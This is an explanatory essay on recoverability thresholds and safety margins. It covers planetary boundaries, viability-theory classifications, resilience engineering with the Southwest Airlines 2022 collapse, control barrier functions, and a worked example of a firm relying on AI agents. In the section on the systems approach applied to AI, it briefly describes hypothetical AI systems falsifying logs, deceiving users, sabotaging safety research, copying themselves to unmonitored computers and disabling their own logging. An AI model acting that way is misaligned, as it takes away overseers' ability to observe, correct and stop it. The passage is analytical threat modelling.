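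| Aerosols | Difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres | 0.1 | 0.076 | Within the limit |
| Ozone layer | Average thickness in Dobson units | At least 276 | 285 | Within the limit |

In 2025, ocean acidification became the seventh planetary boundary to be crossed, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025). The count was still seven in 2026, and Thompson reports that all seven were at their worst recorded values. Only the ozone layer and aerosols have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

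### Tipping points and gradual risk

The consequences of crossing these limits differ widely. Rockström and colleagues based some of them on a suspected tipping point, such as the level of warming beyond which the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would melt. For other processes, such as land use, they knew of no tipping point for the whole planet. But clearing forests gradually weakens the planet's ability to absorb carbon, and it can push individual forests or lakes past their own tipping points.

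Only a suspected tipping point can serve as a recoverability threshold, and the limit is set short of it. The freshwater limit is not based on one. Richardson and colleagues measured how much of the world's land had unusual river flow in each year from 1661 to 1860 and set the limit near the top of that range. Crossing it shows that rivers have changed, but not whether people could restore them. The limit of zero for untested chemicals is a precautionary rule and does not describe a state of the planet.

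Richardson and colleagues say that none of their limits marks a single point at which the planet would shift, and they renamed the zone of uncertainty the "zone of increasing risk". Katherine Richardson, quoted by Thompson, compares a crossed boundary to high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack but does not guarantee one.

People can also bring a system back within a limit after crossing it. The ozone layer has recovered slightly since governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy it. Its thickness still falls below the limit over Antarctica and the far south, but only for three months each year.

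Where risk rises gradually, expected loss is often the better guide, because each extra tonne of pollution does some harm and there is no threshold to avoid. A limit can still be useful as a target that people can check. But treating all nine planetary boundaries as points of no return overstates what scientists know about most of them.

Rockström and colleagues chose their boundary variables pragmatically. Some measure the final damage, such as extinctions, and others measure the human pressure, such as the phosphorus that reaches the sea. A limit on a pressure is not enough to determine whether a state is recoverable. In Martin's irreversible lake, with an inflow of 0.1, the water clears from a phosphorus level of 0.75 but never from 0.90, so monitoring only the inflow would not distinguish the two cases.

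### Safe when left alone, or only with effort

Two states can both lie within every limit and still differ in how much work it takes to keep them there. In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) sort states by what would happen if nobody intervened and by what people could achieve if they did. They compare humanity to a boat that drifts with the current unless someone rows, on a river that flows through sunny and dark regions.

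| In plain words | Their name | What can happen from there |
|---|---|---|
| Safe if left alone | Shelter | The system stays acceptable without any effort |
| Safe after some effort | Glade | People can reach a shelter without a bad period |
| Safe under constant effort, or after a bad period | Lake | People can keep things acceptable by working at it forever, or go through a bad period to reach a shelter |
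| Safe only under constant effort | Backwater | People can keep things acceptable by working at it forever, but can never reach a shelter |
| Bad now or soon, but recoverable | Rest of the "upstream" and "downstream" | People can reach a shelter from upstream, or a backwater from downstream |
| Never good for long | Eddy | Acceptable periods keep returning, but none of them lasts |
| Doomed | Abyss | Things may be acceptable now, but the system will end up in a trench |
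| Lost | Trench | The system can never be acceptable again |

Eddies, abysses and trenches lie beyond the recoverability threshold. All other states are recoverable if time and cost are unlimited. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen et al., 2017) restates the scheme in terms of viability theory. Shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters make up the viability kernel, and shelters are the part that remains if nobody acts. This restatement lets a computer find the regions with Saint-Pierre's deletion algorithm.

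The fish stock shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the port needs 50 units and can close the fishery at any time, but boats take a fixed catch each year unless it does.

- If the boats take 2 units a year, every acceptable stock is a shelter, because a stock of 50 or more keeps growing until it levels off at about 94.
- If they take 4, only stocks above about 52 are shelters. A stock of 51 is a glade, and closing the fishery for a few months lifts it to safety.
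- If they take 6, the stock can never grow fast enough to replace the catch. There are no shelters, and every acceptable stock is a backwater.

A stock of 60 is acceptable in all three cases and is 40 units above the critical size. But in the last case it survives only as long as somebody keeps limiting the fishing, which a safety margin measured in fish would not show.

Heitzig and colleagues argue that the shelters are the most natural candidates for a safe operating space, though humanity may not be in one. They propose a "no-regrets" boundary around all the states from which people can still reach a shelter. Beyond this boundary, life may remain acceptable, but only while people keep managing the planet. Their example is a "machine world" in which people control nature in minute detail because they have irreversibly changed ecosystems that once sustained themselves.

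### Staying comfortable or becoming safe

In a lake, people can either keep life acceptable throughout or eventually reach safety, but not both. Suppose the port's boats would take 10 units a year if nobody stopped them. The port can pay inspectors to hold the catch to 4 units, and life will stay acceptable while inspections continue. But if inspections stop when the stock is at 60, the boats will reduce it to its critical size in about five and a half years. Alternatively, the port can scrap most of its boats. Incomes will be unacceptably low until people find other work, but the remaining boats will be too few to endanger the stock.

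Heitzig and colleagues suggest that the world could face the same choice over energy. A rapid move away from fossil fuels might temporarily reduce welfare in poorer countries, while delay might leave everyone dependent on permanent management. They argue that people should settle such choices before optimising.

That order is debatable. Whether the port should scrap its boats depends on how likely the inspections are to fail and how much people would suffer in the meantime. If the inspections have a 1% chance of collapsing each year, they will probably collapse within a century, which favours scrapping the boats. If the bad years would mean hunger, a small risk may be preferable. Comparing the two is an expected-loss calculation, even if the numbers are rough. The classification ensures that this calculation includes the chance of management failing, which is easy to forget while management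 is working.

Some of these choices also have a deadline. Kittel and colleagues distinguish between lakes where people can postpone the decision forever and lakes where they cannot. They use the example of ducklings on a river, which have only a moment to choose between two streams when a waterfall splits. If the port's money for scrapping boats runs out in three years, putting off the decision for that long amounts to choosing the inspectors.

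Heitzig and colleagues describe four more dilemmas. In a glade, people may prefer to stay where life is better instead of moving to a safer shelter, as when a society adapts to climate change because that seems cheaper than preventing it. In a "port" dilemma, they can improve life now by giving up future options, for example by turning wild land into industrial farms. In a "harbour" dilemma, they can reach a better life or more options by accepting a bad period, for example by colonising other planets at enormous cost. In a "dock" dilemma, they can reach a better life or more options by leaving safety for a time, for example by adopting a promising technology that has unknown risks.

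### When boundaries interact

Rockström and colleagues set each of the nine limits on the assumption that people had crossed none of the others. That assumption no longer holds for any of the limits.

Limits that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intact forest would die at 3°C of warming and that each 10% cleared lowers that threshold by 0.5°C. A 2°C limit on warming would be safe for an intact forest, and a 25% limit on clearing would be safe in a world that had not warmed. But clearing 25% of the forest lowers its threshold to 1.75°C, so the forest would die if both limits were reached.

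The real interactions are harder to measure, and Richardson and colleagues say that no existing model fully captures them. They cite evidence that crossing the limit for either climate or biosphere integrity can make risk rise more steeply in the other. Carbon storage is one link between the two. Plants and soils absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but heat, drought and fire weaken this effect and can turn a forest into a source of carbon. The 2026 assessment raises the possibility that current models overestimate how well land will keep absorbing carbon.

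Heitzig and colleagues used a small model to show how someone who checks the limits one at a time can miss the effects of interactions. A fixed amount of carbon moves between the air, the land and the sea, and people can halve the rate at which they remove it from the land. The limits require enough carbon on land and not too much in the air or the sea. From some states that meet all three limits, the system is likely to break the climate limit and then the land limit before it returns to acceptable conditions. No state is safe without management if the minimum for land is set above the level at which the unmanaged system settles. Heitzig and colleagues chose the numbers largely arbitrarily, so the model illustrates the problem but is not a forecast.

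### Holding variation down

Managers often try to keep a system steady, because people like predictable catches and harvests. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (2015), the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the effects of this in models of a lake, a harvested wild population and a grazed rangeland. In all three, reducing variation over a few years could increase the risk of crossing a threshold. Reducing variation can move the threshold itself, hide signs that the system is weakening, and remove the mild stress that helps living things build tolerance.

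The fish stock's recovery threshold depends on how the port fishes. If the port stops fishing in bad years, the stock can recover from any level above 20 units. If the port promises its customers 4 units a year and always delivers them, the threshold rises to about 52, so a stock of 50 that could easily have recovered will die out.

More variation is not always safer. In the flow-kick model of a fishery, larger but less frequent harvests destroyed the stock. Variation helps the port because its catch falls when the stock does, whereas large harvests on a fixed schedule do not shrink with the stock.

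### Objections and replies

Critics who call the limits arbitrary can point to the freshwater boundary. The original limit was 4,000 cubic kilometres of water consumed a year, and people consume only about 1,700. Richardson and colleagues replaced it with the share of land where river flow or soil moisture is unusual, and by that measure humanity crossed the boundary in 1905. Richardson and colleagues call the new limits preliminary and highly precautionary, and Rockström and colleagues had described the original nine as rough first estimates. These caveats are a fair reply to anyone who expected precision, but they weaken the headline count of crossed boundaries, which rose from three to seven partly because definitions changed. The measurements are better evidence of decline, since carbon dioxide has risen regardless of where the limit is set.

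Global averages can also hide regional damage. Aerosols are within their global limit, but the haze over southern Asia and eastern China exceeds the limit proposed for monsoon regions. Similarly, about 84% of the original tropical forest remains in the Americas but only 38% in Asia. Richardson and colleagues partly address this by setting separate limits for tropical, temperate and boreal forests, and by measuring changes in fresh water place by place before adding them up. But their framework still concerns the stability of the whole planet, so a region can suffer badly without affecting the global result.

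A limit may also encourage people to pollute right up to it. In 2018 the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued that the idea of a safe operating space for biodiversity was vague and encouraged harmful policies. If ten extinctions per million species a year count as safe, a government may see no reason to prevent the first nine. Defenders can reply that the limit is already cautious, and Richardson and colleagues add an aspirational goal of about one extinction, close to the natural rate. This reply works well where there is a tipping point, because stopping at the limit prevents the disaster. It works less well where harm is gradual, because the only reason to do better than the limit is to avoid the losses that occur below it, so people have to count those losses too.

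Finally, critics object that the boundaries present value judgements as science. Rockström and colleagues acknowledged that, although thresholds exist whatever people want, the position of a boundary depends on how much risk societies choose to take. Public summaries are less explicit about this choice. The website of the Planetary Health Check (2026), the annual assessment, calls the boundaries "scientifically defined guardrails" and does not mention the choice in its introduction.

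Downing, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from generations of sustainability concepts*, add that the framework does not adequately cover people's minimum needs. They argue that the distribution of resources, opportunities and waste determines what is safe, and for whom. The economist Kate Raworth had already proposed adding a social minimum to the environmental limits, so that a world with a stable climate and widespread poverty would not count as acceptable.

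Accounting for people's needs can also tighten environmental limits. *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* notes that the planet can tolerate somewhat more warming and air pollution than people can, and estimates that 2°C of warming would expose two billion people to lethal heat. A limit that protects the ice sheets may therefore be too loose for people in the hottest places.

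## Resilience engineering

Whether a hospital or an airline can recover from a failure depends largely on what people manage to do once it has begun. Resilience engineering studies that ability. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* defines a resilient system as one that can adjust how it works before, during and after a disturbance to keep performing as required.

Resilience engineers doubt that anyone can list all disturbances in advance. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) argues that every organisation has limited resources and works in changing conditions, so its plans, rules and software never cover everything that happens. He defines a surprise as an event that shows people were wrong about how their system works, rather than just a rare event from a known list. He also cites a finding by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle that systems tuned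 to withstand expected disturbances can become fragile to unexpected ones. A margin sized for a list of shocks, like the port's allowance for losing 30 units of fish, would therefore leave an organisation exposed to other shocks, so it also needs capacity that people can use for whatever happens.

### Drift towards an unseen boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains how organisations lose their margins without noticing. He describes daily work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The business fails beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Small everyday variations show people which shortcuts work. Over time, both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

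People often can't see that boundary because hazardous workplaces have several layers of defence. If a plant has three independent safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100, all three fail together 1 time in a million. If two have lapsed unnoticed, the figure rises to 1 in 100, but an ordinary day at the plant looks the same as before. Anyone who calculates expected loss from the original design will underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000.

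Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different groups had dealt with the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetables. Each was trying to save money or time in its own area, and none could see how its choices combined with the others'. How close one group was to the boundary depended on what the others had done.

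A wider safety margin may not help for long. A driver with better brakes, for example, may go faster. Rasmussen argues that safety then depends on how much room people have to recover once they begin to lose control, and a redesign can shrink that room. Safety campaigns counter the drift toward the boundary only while they continue. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it, because he thinks this can be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

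Rasmussen supports the model with court reports from Zeebrugge and other disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such reports leave out organisations that faced the same pressures without an accident, so they cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. The model gives a reason to expect a margin to shrink, but it has no units and so gives no way to calculate how much is left.

### Four meanings of resilience

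Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, separates four things that people mean by the word. A hospital can illustrate them:

- *Rebound* is a return to normal after a disruption. The hospital loses power and is fully working again the next day.
- *Robustness* is the ability to absorb a wider range of expected disturbances. The hospital has a generator, so a power cut doesn't stop its work.
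- *Graceful extensibility* is the ability to stretch when events exceed what the system was designed for. After a train crash, staff postpone routine operations and treat patients in the corridors.
- *Sustained adaptability* is the ability to keep adapting over many years, as patients, treatments and budgets change.

Erik Hollnagel, another founder of the field, describes resilience through four abilities, which *Resilience times four* (2015) lists as responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. The hospital's staff must know what to do when casualties arrive, monitor how many beds are free, anticipate next winter's flu, and learn from earlier emergencies, including those that went well. The abilities depend on each other. For example, if staff have no way to open more beds, monitoring the free ones only gives them earlier warning that the hospital will be full.

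### How capacity runs out

Graceful extensibility is the sense of resilience closest to a recoverability threshold. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, starts from the fact that every unit, such as a ward or a fire crew, can handle only a limited range of demands. As demands grow, the unit uses up its capacity to respond, and when none is left it is *saturated*. The risk of saturation depends on how the remaining capacity compares with what current and coming events will require. A system that cannot control this risk is *brittle*, and its performance may collapse suddenly.

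A unit close to saturation needs help from its neighbours, who have to give up some of their own time and staff. Woods calls it reciprocity when one unit helps now and trusts that others will help it later. Help also has to come early, so fire commanders try to keep a crew in reserve. Crews they request only once the need is certain may arrive too late.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an airline's schedulers can repair C broken crew assignments a day, and ordinary problems break D a day. Each assignment left unrepaired breaks another k by the next day, because a crew in the wrong city also misses its next flight. The daily change in the backlog B is

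$$\Delta B = D + kB - C$$

If C is 1,000, D is 600 and k is 0.25, a backlog shrinks if it is below 1,600 and grows if it is above that. At a backlog of 2,000, the schedulers can no longer catch up by themselves, but the airline can still borrow staff who repair another 300 assignments a day, or cancel two thirds of its flights, which reduces D to 200.

| Action | Largest backlog from which the airline can recover | How long it can wait, starting from 2,000 |
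|---|---|---|
| Keep flying the full schedule | 1,600 | Already too late |
| Borrow staff | 2,800 | 4 days |
| Cancel two thirds of flights | 3,200 | 6 days |

The minimum recoverable state is the largest backlog that people can still clear with the staff and authority they have. It depends on spare capacity, on whether someone notices the backlog growing, and on whether that person is allowed to reduce output to stop it. For example, if the only manager at an airline who can cancel flights hears about the backlog after it has passed this limit, cancelling flights no longer helps.

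Woods wants organisations to let the people closest to events take the initiative, but warns that groups who act without coordination can work at cross-purposes. For example, a hospital ward that protects its own free beds can leave the emergency department with nowhere to send its patients. He also warns that organisations often respond to surprises by demanding stricter obedience to rules, which discourages the initiative they will need next time.

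### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest Airlines went through a collapse of this kind over Christmas 2022. Much of the evidence comes from the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023), where Southwest's chief operating officer (Watterson, 2023) and the president of its pilots' union (Murray, 2023) testified.

In the last quarter of 2022, Southwest had completed 99.1% of its flights, its best figure in several years. Managers knew that a winter storm was coming and cancelled some flights in advance. But the weather was worse than forecast, and the airline had to cancel almost all its flights in Denver from the evening of 21 December to the morning of the 23rd. It did the same at Chicago Midway from midday on the 22nd to the end of the 23rd.

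A quarter of Southwest's crews started and ended their work at those two airports. Crews usually worked for three days at a time, flying all over the country, so when a crew was stuck in Denver, its later flights elsewhere had no staff. By 24 December, according to Watterson, a weather problem had become a crew scheduling problem. The software could reassign crews only if it had up-to-date records of their schedules, and the schedulers could not update those records fast enough. The airline kept cancelling flights at short notice, which created more schedule changes.

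Murray describes how the pilots experienced this. Schedulers had to track crews by hand and told dispatchers they could not handle any more inquiries. Crews spent hours on hold. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers instead of flying the planes. Almost all of the cancelled flights had a captain and first officer.

Southwest had enough pilots but could not match them to its aircraft, because its schedulers had run out of capacity to rebuild broken assignments. Watterson testified that the airline had more employees per aircraft than ever before, so measuring its spare capacity by headcount would have shown a comfortable margin.

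On 26 December, managers cancelled two thirds of the flights for the next three days. With fewer flights to staff, they moved crews and aircraft to where they were needed, and they resumed the full schedule on 30 December. During the collapse, Southwest operated 517 flights without passengers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) puts the total at 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers. Murray gives an estimated cost to the airline of $820 million.

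Southwest's managers had the authority to sacrifice output, and using it worked, much as closing a fishery can save a stock. But they didn't use it until five days after the storm hit Denver. Murray also objects that they cancelled flights that appeared to have no crew without checking who was available, which broke more assignments. In the model above, if the mass cancellation breaks 500 assignments, the airline can wait only four days instead of six.

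Whether Southwest's state on 24 December was recoverable depends on what had to be recovered. The airline restored its schedule within a week, but it could not undo the disruption to passengers who missed Christmas.

### The resilience triangle

Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a more measurable idea of resilience in 2003, for communities struck by earthquakes. Let Q(t) be the percentage of normal function available at time t. If the earthquake strikes at t₀ and recovery is complete at t₁, the loss of resilience is

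$$R = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \big(100 - Q(t)\big)\,dt$$

On a graph, a sudden drop in function followed by a steady recovery forms a triangle, and R is its area. If function falls to 50% and climbs back evenly over ten days, R is 250 percent-days, equal to losing two and a half days of full function. A smaller drop or a faster recovery reduces R. Bien and colleagues' test similarly measures a recovery by adding up a shortfall over time.

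Southwest deliberately cut its schedule to about a third for three days, which gives a loss area of about 200 percent-days, or two days of normal flying. The airline normally scheduled roughly 4,000 flights a day, so the 16,900 cancellations equal a little over four days of flying. The deliberate cut accounts for about half of that loss.

This measure makes disruptions easy to compare, but it captures only rebound and doesn't show how much capacity was left. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida led Southwest to cancel more than 2,200 flights at a cost of $75 million. The cancellations amounted to little more than half a day's flying, so the disruption's triangle was small. Yet Murray says the underlying failure, the airline's inability to manage its crews after bad weather, was the same.

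The triangle can also discourage early action if managers look only at the first few days, because cancelling two thirds of the flights increases the loss immediately and the benefit comes later. A manager who considers the whole recovery has a reason to cancel sooner, but has to estimate how the backlog would grow otherwise, and the triangle doesn't provide that estimate.

### Hard to measure, easy to apply afterwards

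Woods and Hollnagel, in *Prologue*, complain that hindsight has dominated efforts to improve safety. Critics can say the same of resilience engineering. *Southwest airlines*, a Surfing Complexity blog post of 28 December 2022, called the airline a clear example of brittleness while it was still cancelling most of its flights. If every organisation that collapses is called brittle and every one that survives is called resilient, the labels add no information beyond the outcome.

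Woods lists three ways systems become brittle, and Southwest fits all three. It exhausted its ability to respond, which he calls decompensation. Its departments worked at cross-purposes, since the program that rerouted aircraft took little account of where the crews were. It also kept using outdated methods after the failure of October 2021. But these categories are broad enough to fit most organisational failures, so the match is at best weak support for the theory.

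Defenders can point out that some people saw the danger beforehand. On 7 November 2022, Murray said on a podcast that he feared Southwest was "one thunderstorm" from a complete meltdown. The airline's chief executive admitted the same month that it had outgrown its tools, as Schlangenstein and Beene reported in *‘We’re behind,’ Southwest CEO admitted just a month ago* (2022). But the union had been giving warnings since 2014, and a warning repeated for long enough will probably come true. By the union's count, Southwest had suffered a major failure about every 18 months since 2011, which gives any seven-week period about a 9% chance of containing one.

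Comparing airlines provides better evidence. The same storm hit Southwest's competitors, many of which recovered quickly, and Murray says other airlines used the same crew scheduling product without trouble. So neither the storm nor the product alone explains the collapse. The difference must lie in how Southwest had arranged its network, staff and systems, though the comparison does not show which mattered most.

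Woods addresses the measurement problem by tracking how close each unit is to saturation. In November 2022, Southwest could have estimated how many assignments its schedulers could rebuild in a day, and how many would break if Denver and Midway closed together. Comparing the two figures would have given a testable prediction, which a general label like "brittle" does not provide.

Since the collapse, Southwest has improved a dashboard that alerts managers when operations approach set thresholds, and arranged for extra staff to help when a crew backlog starts to form. Watterson notes that the airline ranked third for punctuality among the ten largest American carriers in January 2023, despite several snowstorms in Denver. This is mildly encouraging, but in his testimony he mentions no test as severe as losing both bases at once.

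People can measure saturation only where they think to look. Woods expects surprises to come from elsewhere, so a dashboard cannot replace general spare capacity. However, the Southwest case is weak evidence that surprises are impossible to list, because *Complexity of increasing knowledge flows* (2023) describes the failure of computer and communication systems in extreme weather as an already known risk. It concludes that organisations need to invest in their ability to adapt before a catastrophe.

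Expected loss could have supported that investment too. If an $820 million collapse happens once in ten years, it costs an average of $82 million a year, which an airline can compare with the price of better scheduling. The idea of saturation instead helps an airline decide where to spend the money. Southwest hired more than 11,600 people in 2022, but the collapse began with a shortage of scheduling capacity.

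### The systems approach applied to AI

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, likewise treats safety as a problem of control that involves everyone from legislators to machine operators. A 2026 essay with the same title as her book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies her approach to the risk of people losing control of AI. Its author worked on models of this risk at the UK's AI Security Institute.

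According to the essay, any controller, such as a company, regulator or court, has to observe what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and be able to act. Each of these can fail. A company that runs an AI system relies on logs to see what the system does, so falsified logs would hide its behavior. Southwest's schedulers had a milder version of this problem when they lost track of their crews. A regulator may have too few staff to analyse what it learns, or the industry may influence it. If an AI system copies itself to computers that nobody monitors, people can no longer observe or stop it.

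Another weakness is that safety standards can take years to change, as Leveson notes. Rasmussen reported in 1997 that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed rules, and increasingly relied on a general duty to keep workplaces safe. A general duty keeps up with new technology more easily, but it leaves companies to work out what safety requires while they are under pressure to cut costs.

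The essay's most important point is that AI can affect the people and institutions that are supposed to control it. Unlike a storm that disrupts an airline's schedule, an AI system could deceive its users, sabotage the research meant to make it safer, or help a company lobby against regulation. Even without a hostile aim, automating research leaves fewer people who might notice or report a problem. Each loss of control can make the next one easier, so the essay describes a gradual movement towards a state from which nobody can recover. Similarly, in the airline model, unrepaired assignments break others.

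The same technology could strengthen control, for example by helping investigators trace which AI system carried out an action, or by protecting people from manipulation. But the essay only identifies where control could fail, and does not measure how close any company or government is to losing it.

Woods's idea of saturation suggests one way to start measuring a safety margin. Suppose a company's AI agents cause an average of six incidents a day, and each engineer can investigate five a day. Two engineers seem to be enough, so the company moves the other eight to different work. On a day with 20 incidents, ten go uninvestigated. If one of those ten involves an agent that has switched off its own logging, that agent's next incident will be harder to detect.

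## The four definitions compared on one case

The four definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same example, here an invented firm that settles insurance claims. AI agents handle the 100 claims that arrive each day, and the firm keeps enough trained staff to handle s claims a day by hand. The agents then stop working permanently. The firm starts retraining other employees, and each day of retraining lets it handle 2 more claims a day. If the backlog exceeds 1,000 claims, the firm's clients leave and it closes.

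### Deriving the threshold

After t days the staff can handle s + 2t cases a day, so the backlog grows by 100 − s − 2t a day and reaches

$$B(t) = (100 - s)\,t - t^2$$

It peaks when capacity catches up with the 100 new cases a day, after (100 − s)/2 days. The peak is

$$B_{\max} = \frac{(100 - s)^2}{4}$$

The peak backlog stays at or below 1,000 only if 100 − s is at most 63.2, so s must be at least about 37. If s is 37, the backlog peaks at 992 after a month and disappears after two. If s were 30, it would peak at 1,225.

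Now suppose five days pass before anyone notices the failure. The staff keep handling s cases a day, but nobody starts retraining, so 5(100 − s) cases pile up first. The firm survives if

$$5\,(100 - s) + \frac{(100 - s)^2}{4} \le 1000$$

which requires s to be at least about 46. If nobody touches the agents' cases at all during those five days, 500 pile up and s has to be at least 56.

The retraining rate is the most doubtful number here. If retraining adds only 1 case per day to capacity each day, the peak doubles to (100 − s)²/2, and s must be at least 56 even when someone notices at once. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect human abilities to return once they remove an AI system, even though the skilled staff and their unwritten knowledge may be gone. Rehiring is possible but may be expensive. Hong (2026) reports in *‘AI rebounding’* that employers are asking nearly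 20% of the American workers they replaced with AI to come back, and that those workers want higher pay and job security.

Relearning also matters in the model from *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026). People in the model tend to copy colleagues who earn more, and their skills grow with practice and fade while they rely on AI. If an expert's independent work is worth 1, a population of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. A population that already relies on AI returns to independent work only when the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 0.49, which makes returning easier. The speed at which skills fade does not affect the threshold.

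### The same border in four forms

In viability theory, the state consists of the existing backlog B, the staff's capacity s and whether the agents work. Once they have failed, and as long as s is below 100, the viability kernel contains the states where

$$B + \frac{(100 - s)^2}{4} \le 1000$$

A firm with a backlog of 300 and an s of 50 is inside the kernel. With the same backlog and an s of 40, it is outside, although its backlog is less than a third of the fatal level. While the agents are working, whether a firm is inside depends on whether the modeller counts their failure as a possible disturbance. If not, even a firm with no trained staff is inside. If the agents could fail on any day, a firm with no backlog needs an s of at least 37. An observer cannot tell from daily output whether the firm meets this threshold, because the agents settle 100 cases a day whatever s is. *Short-Term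 Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly describes how firms that reduce their staff may maintain their output while losing the capacity to recover.

For a control barrier function, an engineer can move everything to one side:

$$h = 1000 - B - \frac{(100 - s)^2}{4}$$

With no backlog and an s of 60, h is 600. Cutting s to 50 would lower h to 375, and cutting it to 35 would lower h to −56, so a safety filter would block the cut to 35. After a failure, h stays constant if the firm retrains at full speed, just as a car's margin stays constant under full braking. Each day without retraining lowers h by 100 − s. If s is 46, h starts at 271 and falls by 54 a day, so it is 1 after five days.

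This function assumes one fixed recovery plan, retraining as fast as possible. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build a barrier function from any such plan by simulating it forward from the present state. The system has to stay acceptable throughout the simulation and end in a set of states where it can remain indefinitely. Without the condition on the end state, if the firm looked only 20 days ahead, it would wrongly judge an s of 30 sufficient, because the backlog would only just have reached 1,000, even though it would still be growing by 30 a day.

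A poor plan makes the safe set too small. If the firm planned to add only 1 case a day when it could add 2, its barrier function would exclude every s from 37 to 55. Chen and colleagues found that in many practical problems a good plan can make the set nearly as large as possible. No plan beats retraining at full speed for this firm, so planning to do that gives it the largest possible set.

To set a safe operating space, the firm would choose s as its boundary variable and estimate where the danger lies. Suppose it expects to notice a failure within five days and then, each day, to raise its capacity by 1 to 2 cases a day. In the best case s must be at least 37, and in the worst case 60. The firm sets its limit at 60 and doesn't need to know which case is true. But a limit on s ignores the backlog. With an s of 60 and a backlog of 700, the firm would fail even if it noticed at once and retrained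 at full speed. In Lambiotte's model, two populations with the same average skill and the same use of AI can end in opposite states, depending on whether the people who still work without AI hold most of the skill. A single figure for s could also hide a similar difference between two firms.

Resilience engineers would ask who would notice that the agents had failed and who could lend staff. Noticing the failure may not be enough, because staff also have to find its cause. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) reports that when the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its network in July 2022, more than 12 million customers lost service, and staff needed about 14 hours to find the cause even though the failure was obvious. In the insurance firm, every day spent on the wrong diagnosis delays the retraining.

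The value of borrowed staff depends on when they arrive. If another department can handle 10 cases a day from the start, the firm needs only 27 staff of its own (s = 27). If the help arrives on the tenth day, it needs 30. A similar case is Australia's Commonwealth Bank, which decided in 2025 to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls. The staff's union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*. The bank reversed the cuts and admitted an "error", according to Information Age. The team leaders were the bank's lent capacity, but the union's account doesn't show how long they could have kept answering phones.

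| | Viability theory | Control barrier functions | Safe operating space | Resilience engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people need to know | How the system changes, and every available control | The same, or one recovery plan that works | A measurable quantity and a rough danger zone | Who does the work, what they can see and what they may decide |
| May the system leave the acceptable set? | Not from the kernel, but yes from its capture basin | No | It may cross the limit, which lies short of the suspected danger | Yes, if people can restore what matters |
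| Does constant effort count as safe? | Yes | Yes | The basic version leaves this open | Only while people can sustain it |
| How it treats surprise | Covers only the disturbances in the model | The same, often assuming the worst within stated bounds | Adds a buffer | Keeps spare capacity and lets people improvise |
| What it gives the user | The set of recoverable states | A margin, and a verdict on each proposed action | A limit on one or more quantities | Weak points to fix, without an exact border |

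The row on effort matters for this firm because unused skills fade. If s falls by 10% a year without practice, a firm that starts at 60 drops below 37 in the fifth year. Under viability theory, the starting state is still safe because the firm could keep training people. Kittel and colleagues would compute a separate kernel for the case where nobody acts, and this firm would not be in it. The firm could keep s up by having staff settle some cases by hand. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a model in which doing 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more human capability than the baseline when the AI was highly capable.

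### What expected loss would recommend

Suppose the firm is worth $10 million to its owners, and each daily case that staff can handle manually adds $5,000 a year in costs. Keeping enough trained staff for 37 cases a day (s = 37) then costs $185,000 a year. If the agents have a 1% chance of failing permanently each year, a firm with no trained staff has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. That is less than the staff would cost, so a firm minimizing expected loss would keep none. It would keep them only if the yearly chance of failure exceeded 1.85%.

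This can be good advice. An investor who owns 100 such firms, each using agents that fail independently, would save $18.5 million a year on staff and lose an average of one firm a year, worth $10 million. If a failed firm's clients can easily move to another firm and its employees can easily find work, the calculation leaves out little harm, and a rule that forced every firm to keep an s of 37 would waste money.

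The same advice becomes dangerous if all 100 firms rely on one supplier. The investor's expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance that every firm fails at once. No other firm would have room for their clients, so the harm is greater than that of 100 separate failures. A thorough expected-loss calculation would include the extra harm, but each firm's calculation leaves it out.

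The probability is also hard to estimate, because only long outages matter. Even with no trained staff, the firm could start retraining and survive an outage of up to 11 days. ITWeb's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026), written by a telecoms supplier, describes ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failing on 3 September 2026. Claude was down for nearly three hours, in which the invented firm would have built up about 12 cases. The firm can learn very little from a record of such outages about the chance of one that lasts for weeks.

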